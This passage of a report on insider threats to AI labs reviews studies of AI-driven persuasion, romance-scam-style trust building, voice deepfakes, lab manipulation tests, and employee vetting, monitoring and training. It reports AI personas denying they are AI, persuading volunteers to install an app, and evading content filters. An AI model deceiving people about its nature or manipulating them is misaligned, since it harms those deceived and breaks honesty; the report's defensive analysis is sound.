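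The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what would happen at a lab. The finding most likely to apply to a lab is that accurate details about someone's work make an email more convincing, since this held for both university employees and workers in many other jobs. The low cost of tailoring emails also applies, because it doesn't depend on who receives them. A lab can't assume that a message is genuine just because it names the right project and colleague, and training based only on clumsy, generic examples wouldn't prepare employees for tailored emails.

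## Experiments on trust, persuasion and impersonation by AI

Recruiting a source usually takes weeks or months of conversation, so click rates for single emails don't show whether software could do it. Researchers have come closer to answering that question by measuring how much people trust an AI they believe is a person, how far an AI can change people's minds, and how often people notice that a voice or face is fake.

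### A week of messages with two strangers

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a recruitment, which lasted seven days. It studied romance-baiting, a scam in which a stranger spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text and then steers the victim into a fake investment. The researchers told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and that each volunteer would chat with two people. One partner was a university staff member, but the other was an AI built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025.

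Twenty-two volunteers, most from a university community, finished the week. They had agreed to text each partner on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day, without calls or pictures. The staff had six hours of training. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' manuals but kept the conversations platonic. Software around the AI model slowed its replies, kept them short and stored summaries of earlier days. The AI still made mistakes, such as forgetting a volunteer's name or introducing itself twice, but volunteers accepted its apologies for being forgetful.

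At the end, the volunteers rated both partners on a five-point scale, using statements from three published questionnaires. The statements covered reliability (such as whether the partner would keep a promise), emotional trust (such as whether the volunteer could confide in the partner) and how connected the volunteer felt. The researchers averaged the answers into one trust score, which was higher for the AI (p = 0.007). The evidence was strongest for emotional trust. The AI also scored higher on reliability, but the evidence for that difference was weaker (p = 0.076). A spy needs that kind of trust too, because a source has to believe that the handler will pay and keep the secret.

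On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. The AI succeeded with 46 percent of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human with 18 percent (about four). Gressel and colleagues used the request as a stand-in for installing a fake investment program. At an AI company, getting an employee to install something could itself be an attack. But the volunteers knew they were in a university study, which probably made the request seem safe. The human also suggested a puzzle game, while the AI suggested a productivity app that its persona had claimed, two days earlier, to be helping a friend improve, so some volunteers may have preferred the AI's app or wanted to help.

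The sample is too small for the percentages to be reliable. The true rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 65 percent for the AI and from 7 to 39 percent for the human. Each volunteer received both requests, so the comparison depends on how many people agreed to one but not the other. By an exact test for paired answers, the difference between ten installs for the AI and four for the human is statistically significant only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. Another ten people enrolled but dropped out before the end.

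The human partners may also have been less effective than real scammers, who have months of practice and far stronger reasons to succeed. Volunteers sent 70 to 80 percent of their messages to the AI, which was available all day and kept asking about their lives. Part of its advantage may have come from the attention it gave them. An attacker would benefit either way, because handlers in the court cases were limited more by time than by money.

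When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly guessed which one. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight bias, the tendency to reinterpret past events once the outcome is known. But hindsight bias can make people feel they knew all along without making their guesses correct. The volunteers must have noticed real differences but seen no reason to act on them. An engineer with a single new online friend would find the task harder because they would have no human partner to compare with the AI.

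Asking the friend directly whether it's an AI wouldn't help much. A few volunteers became suspicious during the week, but the AI's denials reassured them. The researchers later instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to keep up the human persona, then asked them five versions of the question, 20 times each. None of the models admitted to being an AI.

### Inside the scam compounds

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most had been low-level scammers, many of them forced into the work by traffickers, and 30 had been managers, money launderers, AI specialists or other senior staff.

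In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff made first contact with victims and built trust. The figure comes from that division's headcount, but the paper's abstract applies it to scam labor in general. The staff who built trust followed scripts and dropped targets who were poor, skeptical or slow to reply. Once a victim trusted them, they had to pass the conversation to a senior colleague, who handled the money. Insiders thought this last step was too important to leave to software.

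All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onward said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate and polish messages and to draft replies from the chat history. None described a compound that had fully automated trust-building. The main obstacle was that forced labor was still cheaper than paying for the models. An intelligence service would have a reason to switch to AI sooner, because its trained officers cost much more than forced laborers.

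The conversations are also hard for automatic filters to catch. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 invented week-long dialogues through content filters from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The filters flagged some of them, but only for innocent remarks, such as a joke that one filter misclassified as harassment. Early romance scam messages are friendly and supportive, and a recruiter's first questions about an engineer's work would look just as harmless.

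### Changing people's minds

Far more people have taken part in experiments on persuasion, many of them about politics. In a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. GPT-4 had a success rate of 64.4 percent when it had personal details about its opponent, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). The same result is also widely quoted as GPT-4 having 81 percent higher odds of success than a human without such details.

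Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave human persuaders a stronger incentive by paying them for success. Participants took a quiz while a persuader argued for a right or wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded more people than the paid humans did, even when arguing for a wrong answer.

Researchers disagree about how much personal details help AI persuade people. A 2025 experiment led by Kobi Hackenburg of Oxford University, with 76,977 participants and 19 models, found that personalization added little and that the number of facts in a conversation mattered much more. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the findings may conflict because researchers define and use personalization differently. It was unclear in 2025 whether AI was generally more persuasive than people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large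 Language Models* (2025) combined earlier studies and found no consistent difference.

Four experiments in 2025 and 2026 gave a clearer answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table gives the average change in points, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

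| Human persuaders | Change they achieved | How much further AI moved opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them. They used more facts afterward, but their results did not clearly improve, and the AI stayed about four points ahead.

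The AI's advantage seems to have come from the length and speed of its replies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. An AI posing as a person would have to keep to similar limits, because people can't write that much that quickly. It might then be about as persuasive as a champion debater. That would still probably make it more persuasive than most handlers, and it could hold many conversations at once.

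Participants were also poor judges of whether they were hearing the truth. How strongly they felt that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. This would help a recruiter who had invented an employer and a cause.

The fourth experiment measured an action, how much of a £1 bonus participants gave to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or one of 18 professional fundraisers. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

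Most of these effects faded. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months.

### From an opinion to a betrayal

Giving away an employer's secrets can lead to prison and usually means deceiving colleagues. Participants in these experiments had little or nothing to lose when they changed their minds about a policy, gave up some pence from a bonus, or installed an app that they could delete a minute later.

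An AI that changes opinions well may not be equally good at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work that found the two effects were unrelated and that conversations full of facts did less to produce political action. Their donation experiment shows that AI can do both, but they gave it different instructions for raising money than for changing opinions.

An employee's opinions matter most when a recruiter appeals to a cause, such as slowing AI down. The persuasion experiments suggest that an AI could strengthen belief in such a cause, but none tested whether someone who holds that belief would leak anything.

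Average effects also tell only part of the story for a recruiter, who can approach hundreds of employees and needs only one to agree. The reactions of the most receptive few therefore matter more than the typical shift. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 percent of the people who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI. That is a large share, but the proposals concerned British policy, and these people had little personal reason to resist persuasion.

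The experiments probably overstate an attacker's chances in one respect, because the researchers arranged for people to keep talking. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants, and the volunteers in the seven-day study had agreed to a daily minimum. An engineer can ignore a stranger's first message, and neither experiment measured how many engineers would.

In other respects the experiments may understate the danger. The political conversations lasted minutes and nobody offered participants money to break a rule, whereas Conspirator A wrote to Korbein Schultz for well over a year and paid him for each step. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question. If each conversation renews the effect of the last, the fading they measured would offer little protection against a recruiter who writes every day.

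The experiments make it more believable that an AI could write messages like those that won over David Slater, but they give no basis for estimating how many people would respond as he did.

### Recognizing cloned voices and faces

An attacker imitating a colleague on a call may need only a few minutes if the voice or face is convincing. Researchers usually test whether people can detect fake voices by playing short recordings and asking which are real. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many studies put people's accuracy between 60 and 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing between two equally likely answers.

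*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) compared listeners' performance on newer synthetic voices with results from 2021:

| Recordings that listeners judged correctly | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake speech | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real speech | 72.7% | 64.1% |

Listeners caught fake voices about as often as before, even though the technology had improved. They also mistook more real voices for fakes, so they seem to have become more suspicious in general without getting better at telling the two apart.

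At these error rates, an employee's suspicion that a voice is fake is of little use as a warning. If one call in a thousand were fake, the employee would have about a 71 percent chance of suspecting it, but would also suspect about 359 of the 999 real callers, which is too many false alarms to act on.

Clones of a particular person's voice are even harder to detect. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners thought a clone and the real speaker were the same person about 80 percent of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60 percent of the time. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (Erscoi and Kinnunen, 2026), 47 listeners marked the parts of recordings that sounded synthetic, and they did worse than chance on entirely synthetic speech.

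Engineers are probably no better than other people at detecting voice deepfakes. According to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, several studies found that an education in computing made no difference. Practice and training can help. People are also better at detecting deepfakes in their native language, which puts international teams that work in English at a disadvantage.

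People also struggle to tell real video from fake. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) reviews studies in which viewers often confused the two, relied on unhelpful visual clues and overestimated their own ability. Specialized software did considerably better. For audio, however, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* warns that detectors often fail on voices from generators they haven't encountered, and an attacker could use one.

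Tests with recordings differ from real calls in ways that could help either the attacker or the target. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) notes that most studies use short, neutral clips without context. Participants know that some voices are fake and can concentrate on spotting them, whereas an employee on a call may be hurrying to fix an outage for someone who sounds like the boss. But an employee can also ask questions. The manager at Ferrari exposed a cloned voice by asking about a book, a test that didn't depend on the quality of the imitation.

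### How AI companies test for manipulation

In the most detailed tests published, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, using Gemini 3 Pro. Some participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model, which had a hidden goal of steering them toward one choice. A comparison group read cards that argued for one side. The researchers then offered everyone a chance to act, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

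The model generally changed more minds than the cards did on policy and investments. It had less effect on health topics, where it did not clearly change what people did. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries. A company therefore can't assume that a model that fails to sway people about supplements would also fail with engineers discussing their employer.

The researchers also counted manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the policy conversations. These appeared in 30.3 percent of the model's replies when its instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8 percent when it had only the hidden goal. The model was not significantly more successful at changing minds about policy when it used more of these tactics, so counting them is a poor way to judge a model's influence.

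Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety rules in September 2025. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that it could reasonably be expected to add to severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory because research on the subject is young. The framework recommends that models reaching the threshold have security somewhat above RAND's SL2, with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google DeepMind argues that stronger protection would slow innovation too much, because manipulation does harm relatively slowly and society can defend itself.

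In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. The result predates the release of Gemini 4. Google DeepMind's article *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) cautions that behavior in the studies does not necessarily predict behavior outside them. The company plans to extend its research to audio, video and models that can take actions.

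OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the dangers tracked by its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. It said the framework covers only severe harms of a specific kind, and that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It said it would instead limit political uses of its products and investigate misuse. This approach relies more on finding bad actors after a model is available.

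xAI still tests for manipulation, but with a word game between two models. One model tries to get the other to say a secret codeword without using the word itself. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 won 8 percent of its games, and the company concluded that the model's persuasive abilities posed no significant risk. Yet Grok 4.20 was also one of the models in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, where the AI models together out-persuaded world-class debaters. Failing to trick another model into saying a word is weak evidence that a model can't influence a person.

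Google DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's criteria both concern harm on a very large scale. Persuading one engineer to copy a file would hardly count as mass manipulation, although the resulting theft could be serious. A model might therefore fall well short of Google DeepMind's threshold and still help someone trying to recruit an insider at a lab.

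## Studies of vetting, monitoring and training employees

Governments and large companies have long tried to keep potential spies out of sensitive jobs, catch the ones who get in, and teach other employees to recognize attempts to recruit them. Researchers have studied some of these measures closely, though rarely at AI companies and mostly before spy recruiters could use language models.

### What a background check can find

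An ordinary background check confirms an applicant's identity, degrees and past jobs, and looks for a criminal record. A security clearance is a government's decision that someone may see classified information. In the United States, investigators interview the applicant and people who know them, and officials then weigh the findings against guidelines on matters such as debt, drug use and foreign ties. A private lab can't issue clearances to protect its own secrets, but it can use the same guidelines in its own vetting.

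Continuous evaluation means repeating the checks after hiring. The US government now searches criminal, financial and other records of cleared staff automatically, whereas it used to reinvestigate most of them every five or ten years.

Background checks work best against people whose own records show past problems. KnowBe4's North Korean hire passed them by using a stolen identity with a clean record. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing that people using false identities had already applied for jobs there and that it expected more. Meeting applicants in person and comparing them with their documents would be more effective against this fraud than searching further back in the stolen identity's history.

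### When people decide to spy

Most of the American evidence suggests that people usually develop a motive for spying after they are hired. In a government study called Project Slammer, psychologists and counterintelligence specialists interviewed convicted spies at length. Fischer's article *Espionage*, written for the Defense Department's security institute, reports that none of the first 30 spies interviewed had taken a position of trust intending to spy. Typically, they were already psychologically vulnerable, then faced a crisis such as mounting debts or a death in the family, and came to see spying as a way out.

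*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) used public sources to study 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offenses from 1947 onward. At least 68 of them, about a third, had trouble with debt in the six months before they began. Twenty had marital problems. An immediate financial crisis seems to have been the trigger for 16, and a conflict, often at work, for another 16. Court records and news stories leave out much of people's private lives, so the true numbers may be higher. The study has no comparison group of loyal employees with the same problems.

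Some people are exceptions to this pattern because they intend to deceive their employers from the start. Herbig describes Walter Kendall Myers, whom Cuban intelligence recruited and then told to find a job in Washington with access to secrets. He joined the State Department and spied for decades. North Korea's remote workers also plan their deception before they are hired. A lab therefore needs good checks at hiring, but it can't rely on them to predict what an honest new employee will do years later, for example after a divorce.

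The same studies are less clear about how often an outsider starts the process. Of the 116 spies in Fischer's figures whose route into spying is known, 63 percent volunteered, 15 percent were recruited by relatives or friends, and 22 percent were recruited by foreign intelligence services. Herbig's figures imply that foreign services recruited a similar share, about 24 percent, of those who began after 1990. These figures might suggest that a lab should worry more about volunteers than about fake recruiters on LinkedIn.

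But the reason recruits were a minority may no longer hold. Heuer explains in *The Insider Espionage Threat*, another Defense Department paper, that foreign buyers struggled to find the very few cleared Americans willing to sell because they had to search in secret. Software that can write to thousands of people makes that search easier. Recruited spies were also harder to stop. Fischer reports that the authorities caught 44 percent of volunteers in the act but intercepted only 7 percent of recruits before they did damage. These figures leave out spies nobody has caught, and recruits may be overrepresented among them.

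Vetting only the people with direct access also misses people who could work through them. Of the 62 offenders in Herbig's study who had no clearance when they began, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access. A recruiter who can't reach an infrastructure engineer might reach the engineer's spouse or former colleague.

### Screening by nationality

Alfozan is a Saudi citizen and Ding is a Chinese citizen, so some officials see nationality as an obvious thing to screen for. The argument has some force, because a government can pressure its own citizens, and their relatives at home, more easily than it can pressure strangers abroad. In Fischer's figures, 40 of 117 American spies had close foreign relatives, and foreign agents were much more likely to have recruited those 40 than the rest.

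About 65 percent of American spies since 1990 were born in the United States, according to a figure the Federation of American Scientists took from Herbig's 2008 study. This is weaker support for opponents of screening than it sounds, because the other 35 percent is well above the share of naturalized citizens among American adults, which is below one in ten. The figures also cover only Americans, so they provide little evidence about the foreign nationals on a lab's research staff.

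Nationality would be a poor test even if foreign-born employees were more likely to spy, because spying is so rare. Suppose one in 5,000 native-born employees became a spy and foreign-born employees were five times as likely to do so. A lab that excluded foreign-born employees would then lose 999 loyal people for every spy it kept out. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad.

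American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, and often by citizenship, unless another law or a government contract requires it. But under export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a license before any foreign national could use two Anthropic models, and the company had to block its own foreign employees from using them until the department lifted the controls on June 30.

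The US Justice Department's China Initiative shows the harm that broad suspicion can do. The department began the program in 2018 to pursue economic espionage, but many cases concerned academics who had failed to disclose Chinese funding or positions. *MIT Technology Review* found in late 2021 that nearly 90 percent of the defendants it could identify were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter of defendants had been convicted. Prosecutors dropped several cases against professors. The department ended the program in 2022, saying that it had found no bias in individual prosecutions but that the program had fed a perception of bias. In a later survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, led by the sociologist Yu Xie, 72 percent said they did not feel safe as researchers. Respondents may have been more worried than average. Still, an engineer who expects suspicion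 has less reason to tell the security team about a strange message from their home country.

Just Security proposes vetting employees by their conduct and by how much damage their access could do. Most employees would need only basic checks. People who could move model weights or disable safeguards would face detailed questions about regular travel, business ties and contacts with foreign officials. The idea comes from arms export rules, under which nationality alone does not bar some transfers. Nobody has published a test of whether such reviews catch more spies. They would, however, apply to people like Kevin Mallory and Korbein Schultz, American citizens who took money from clients in China and would have passed a screening by nationality.

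Under California law, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. One counterespionage specialist told senators that companies avoid checking candidates for foreign influence because they would have to show them the results. But seeing the report also lets an innocent applicant correct a mistake. Just Security suggests that federal agencies could do the sensitive checks and send labs only a recommendation. Companies would then have no results to show candidates, but applicants would have less chance to respond.

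### Reliability programs for nuclear weapons

The US Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear weapons or the materials for them, and the armed forces run similar programs. Members already hold a high clearance. Every year a supervisor, a medical team, a manager and security officials review whether each person is still fit for the work. Members also take random drug and alcohol tests and have psychological evaluations. Colleagues must report worrying behavior, and a supervisor can take someone off sensitive duties at once without proving anything first, because temporary removal is a precaution under the rules.

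It is hard to tell how well these programs prevent spying, because nuclear sites also have armed guards and rules against working alone, which may prevent thefts too. The programs look for illness, intoxication and instability as well as disloyalty. A sober, contented employee who has come to believe a recruiter's story might pass every review.

The most useful idea for a lab is to remove people from sensitive work in a way that is easy to reverse. Annual medical and psychological reviews would be harder to copy, because American disability law allows medical examinations of employees only for a good job-related reason. A lab might be able to show such a reason for a few dozen people with access to weights, but probably not for thousands.

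### Polygraphs

Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that some security officers want labs to go further. Their suggestions include checks on employees' finances and social media, and even polygraph tests. A polygraph records signs such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions, on the theory that lying changes them, but anxiety about the test also changes them.

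The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) is still the best-known review of the evidence on polygraphs. Its committee examined 57 studies, all about specific incidents and mostly using mock crimes, and concluded that polygraphs could distinguish lies from truth in such cases much better than chance, though far from perfectly. Accuracy is almost certainly lower in general screening, where an examiner has to ask broad questions, such as whether a person has ever revealed a secret. A well-prepared spy may also be able to manipulate the readings.

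The committee imagined 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies, and assumed a polygraph test more accurate than the research supported. A test sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. Raising the threshold for failing would cut the false alarms to 39, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass. The committee therefore recommended that agencies treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, if they use polygraphs at all.

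Failed polygraphs have sometimes helped expose spies. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer selling secrets to Russia, failed a routine polygraph in 1995, which according to Herbig prompted the investigation that led to his arrest a year later. But Aldrich Ames, another CIA officer, passed two while spying for Moscow. The committee thought fear of the test might deter some people and lead others to confess, but warned that overconfidence in polygraphs could lead agencies to relax other precautions.

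The Energy Department later narrowed its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Most private American employers can't legally use polygraphs for screening, although they may request a test in some investigations of a specific theft.

### Finding five insiders among 5,000 employees

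The same arithmetic applies to software that watches for unusual behavior. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, 5 of whom are recruited insiders, and its monitoring system flags 90 percent of the insiders and 1 percent of everyone else. Even a system this accurate would flag about 50 innocent people and only 4 or 5 insiders, because innocent employees far outnumber insiders.

This happens because the base rate is low, meaning that what the test looks for is rare in the population. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

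| Monitoring of 5,000 employees | Insiders flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 insiders; 1% of others wrongly flagged | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| 1 insider; 1% of others wrongly flagged | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |
| 5 insiders; 0.1% of others wrongly flagged | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| 5 insiders; a second, independent test of everyone flagged | 4 | 0.5 | 89% |

Running the system repeatedly makes the problem worse. If it ran once a month and wrongly flagged different people each time, it would flag about 570 innocent employees in a year.

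A second test helps greatly if its errors are unrelated to those of the first, but the errors often overlap. For example, both tests may wrongly flag an engineer who works odd hours on an unusual project. A person who can ask why the engineer was working late provides more independent evidence than another program using the same logs.

An alert should therefore start an inquiry that is quick, private and easy to undo. Investigators can first look for an ordinary explanation, such as a new project or an approved trip. They should also check whether someone else is using the account, because an attacker using a stolen login can look the same in the logs as an employee stealing files. Meanwhile the lab can hold a large file transfer for an hour, which harms an innocent employee far less than a suspension would. The urgency should depend on what is at stake, so an 8 percent chance that someone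 is copying weights justifies an immediate call but would never justify firing anyone.

Monitoring fewer people also makes it practical to investigate each alert carefully. Among 50 people with access to weights, a system that wrongly flags 1 percent would produce an average of one false alarm every two runs. Each alert would be more likely to be correct only if insiders were more common in that group than among other staff, which is plausible because recruiters would target it.

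Nobody knows how accurately real systems detect recruited employees, because there are too few known cases to test them on. PNNL's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), a US national laboratory's report on nuclear facilities, names scarce data as one of the main difficulties. Google has used an AI system called Facade since 2018 to look for suspicious staff activity, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026). Its developers reported in 2024 that it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.01 percent of users, or less than one false alarm among 5,000 people. They trained it on ordinary activity because they had so few real incidents. Google was already using Facade during Ding's repeated uploads, but his reading of widely shared documents may not have looked unusual.

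### Privacy and whistleblowers

Reading employees' messages for signs of anger intrudes far more into their lives than logging who opened or copied a weight file. Herbig describes a study by Eric Shaw and colleagues that scored archived emails for negative feelings and for signs of insider risk, such as personal stress. An employee going through a divorce might score highly without ever considering a crime. Recruiters also tend to write to personal accounts, so a lab that wanted to catch the conversation itself would have to monitor its employees' private messages. Data protection law in Britain and the European Union would make that very hard to justify.

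Software meant to detect disgruntled employees may also flag those with legitimate complaints. Some OpenAI staff began raising concerns about the company's security with its leaders and board before late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher there, sent board members a memo about weak protection against foreign theft and lost his job in 2024. He believed the memo was a major reason, but OpenAI denied this and accused him of leaking information.

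Herbig's defense research covers 209 cases, including both people who gave secrets to journalists, such as Edward Snowden, and people who sold them to foreign governments. Some leaks are crimes that do serious harm, but a lab that takes its warning signs from such a list could treat contact with a reporter or regulator as evidence of espionage.

This would be bad for security as well as unfair. An employee who has no safe way to raise a concern inside the company, or with a regulator, has more reason to confide in a sympathetic stranger, who may be a recruiter. A lab can reduce the risk by monitoring mainly sensitive files and systems, and by forbidding investigators from using the monitoring to identify people who make lawful complaints. Someone outside the security team would need to check that the investigators comply.

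### What phishing training achieves

Training is less intrusive than monitoring, and researchers have tested it on far more people. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months. The company sent them fake phishing emails during their normal work. Some of those who fell for one saw a page explaining the warning signs, a common method known as embedded training. Employees who received this training became more likely to fall for later emails. Lain and colleagues suggest the training may have given them a false sense that the company's security team would protect them.

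Two other measures did better. A short warning at the top of a suspicious email made people less likely to fall for it, and a longer warning with reasons worked no better. Employees also used a button for reporting suspicious emails throughout the study, and their reports uncovered hundreds of real phishing campaigns that the company had not seen before. The reports arrived fast enough to detect a new campaign within minutes, and the security team could handle the workload.

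*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger trial, also found that training has little effect. The researchers randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, to different kinds of embedded training or to none, and sent them ten fake phishing campaigns over eight months. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than untrained employees. Witts reports the same figure in *Phishing Training Falls Short*.

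The hospital system's required annual course made no detectable difference either. Ariana Mirian said in KPBS's *Study concludes cybersecurity training doesn’t work* (2025) that employees who had just taken it were as likely to click as those who had taken it a year earlier. Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least one link, according to SC Magazine UK's *Research*.

The content of the email mattered much more than the training. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a request to update a password, while about 31 percent clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. If an AI system helps an attacker choose a more effective subject, the increase in clicks could easily exceed the 1.7-point reduction from training.

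The effect was small partly because few people read the lessons. HR Dive reported that about three-quarters of employees spent a minute or less on the training page, and a third closed it without engaging. Forcing employees to read the lessons might not help. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of another company's employees, found that embedded training worked mainly as a periodic reminder. Enforcing the training made no difference because even the most susceptible employees already knew about phishing but weren't paying attention at the time.

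These trials measured quick reactions to emails, mostly among people with little reason to expect a foreign spy, so they don't show whether training would help an engineer who has weeks to think about a stranger's offer. The results suggest that a lab shouldn't count a completed course as protection, and that it should make suspicious contact easy to report and measure how often employees report it.

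### Warnings about fake recruiters

Britain's best-known campaign against online recruitment is "Think Before You Link", which the government's protective security agency launched in 2021 after MI5 warned of 10,000 approaches. The agency asks people to recognize a suspicious profile, realize the possible threat, report it to their security manager and remove the contact. An app followed in 2022 to help people judge whether a profile was genuine. American agencies have made short films with a similar purpose, including one based on the Mallory case.

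The advice fits the court cases well because it covers flattery, vague consultancies and offers that seem too generous for the work, all of which appeared in the approaches to Mallory and Schultz. It also encourages reporting, the behavior best supported by the phishing trials.

No published controlled trial shows that the campaign makes people less likely to answer a recruiter or more likely to report one. MI5's count of approaches had roughly doubled by 2023, but this could reflect more spying, better detection or more reports, so it can't be used to evaluate the campaign. The campaign also relies partly on people spotting fake profiles, which AI-generated portraits and fluent writing make harder. Advice about what recruiters request should stay useful for longer, because they eventually have to ask for something that isn't public.

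A lab could test such advice by sending employees harmless approaches from an invented consultancy and counting how many are reported. It would have to tell staff beforehand that it runs such tests and keep the results from managers, or employees might learn to distrust the security team. Awareness also has limits once someone is tempted, as Mallory's case showed.

### Making it easier to come forward

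Employees are often reluctant to report a colleague. In a 1994 poll that Herbig cites, Americans were evenly split between those who would report someone for breaking security rules and those who would first ask the person to stop. In later focus groups, defense staff said they would report behavior with a clear connection to security, such as keeping classified papers at home, but not drinking or marital problems. A lab will probably get more useful reports by asking staff to report a few specific acts, such as someone trying to borrow a login, than by asking them to look out for unhappy coworkers.

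Employees find it harder to report themselves, and doing so matters most after a first mistake. An engineer who has written a paid essay for a fake consultancy may have broken only an employment rule. But if the engineer would be fired for admitting it, the recruiter can threaten to expose them. A lab could promise not to punish anyone who promptly reports an approach, even if they had already replied or taken money. It could not promise immunity from prosecution, and the promise shouldn't cover someone who knowingly handed over secrets.

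American pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA-run system within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and the system has collected more than two million reports. But pilots have professional reasons to share honest mistakes, and nobody has shown that a similar promise gets people to come forward after a spy has begun to recruit them.

Helping employees with personal problems may remove a motive for spying before a recruiter can exploit it. Fischer reports that several Project Slammer studies reached the same main conclusion, that help for employees in crisis would have prevented much of the damage. William Kampiles, who stole a secret manual from the CIA, told interviewers that a frank talk about his problems might have stopped him. Convicted spies have an interest in blaming their employers, so this evidence is suggestive at best. But such help is cheap and would benefit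 many employees who would never spy.

Debt is a case where offering help makes more sense than suspicion. If a tenth of a lab's 5,000 employees had money trouble, and a third of its 5 insiders did, a search for indebted staff would find about 300 innocent people for every insider. A confidential loan or financial adviser could help all of them. This help would have to be separate from the security team, or the people who most needed it would stay away. It should also be open to contractors, who may have access to the same systems as the lab's researchers but earn far less.

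Threats need a different response. Coercion was the main motive in only about 4 percent of the cases in Fischer's article, but those spies were all Americans, and many lab employees have parents or siblings living under governments that can detain them. Constantin reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure staff after they join. A threatened employee needs legal advice, a contact in law enforcement, and someone to call who will treat them as a victim. The lab may have to suspend their access for a while, but if they also expect to lose their career or visa, they may think it safer to keep quiet and comply.

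## Security standards for model weights and what labs say they do

An employee who gives in to a threat or believes a recruiter's story still has to get the weights out of the company. Access controls can make that difficult whatever the employee intends. They also slow down honest researchers, so experts disagree about how strict the controls should be.

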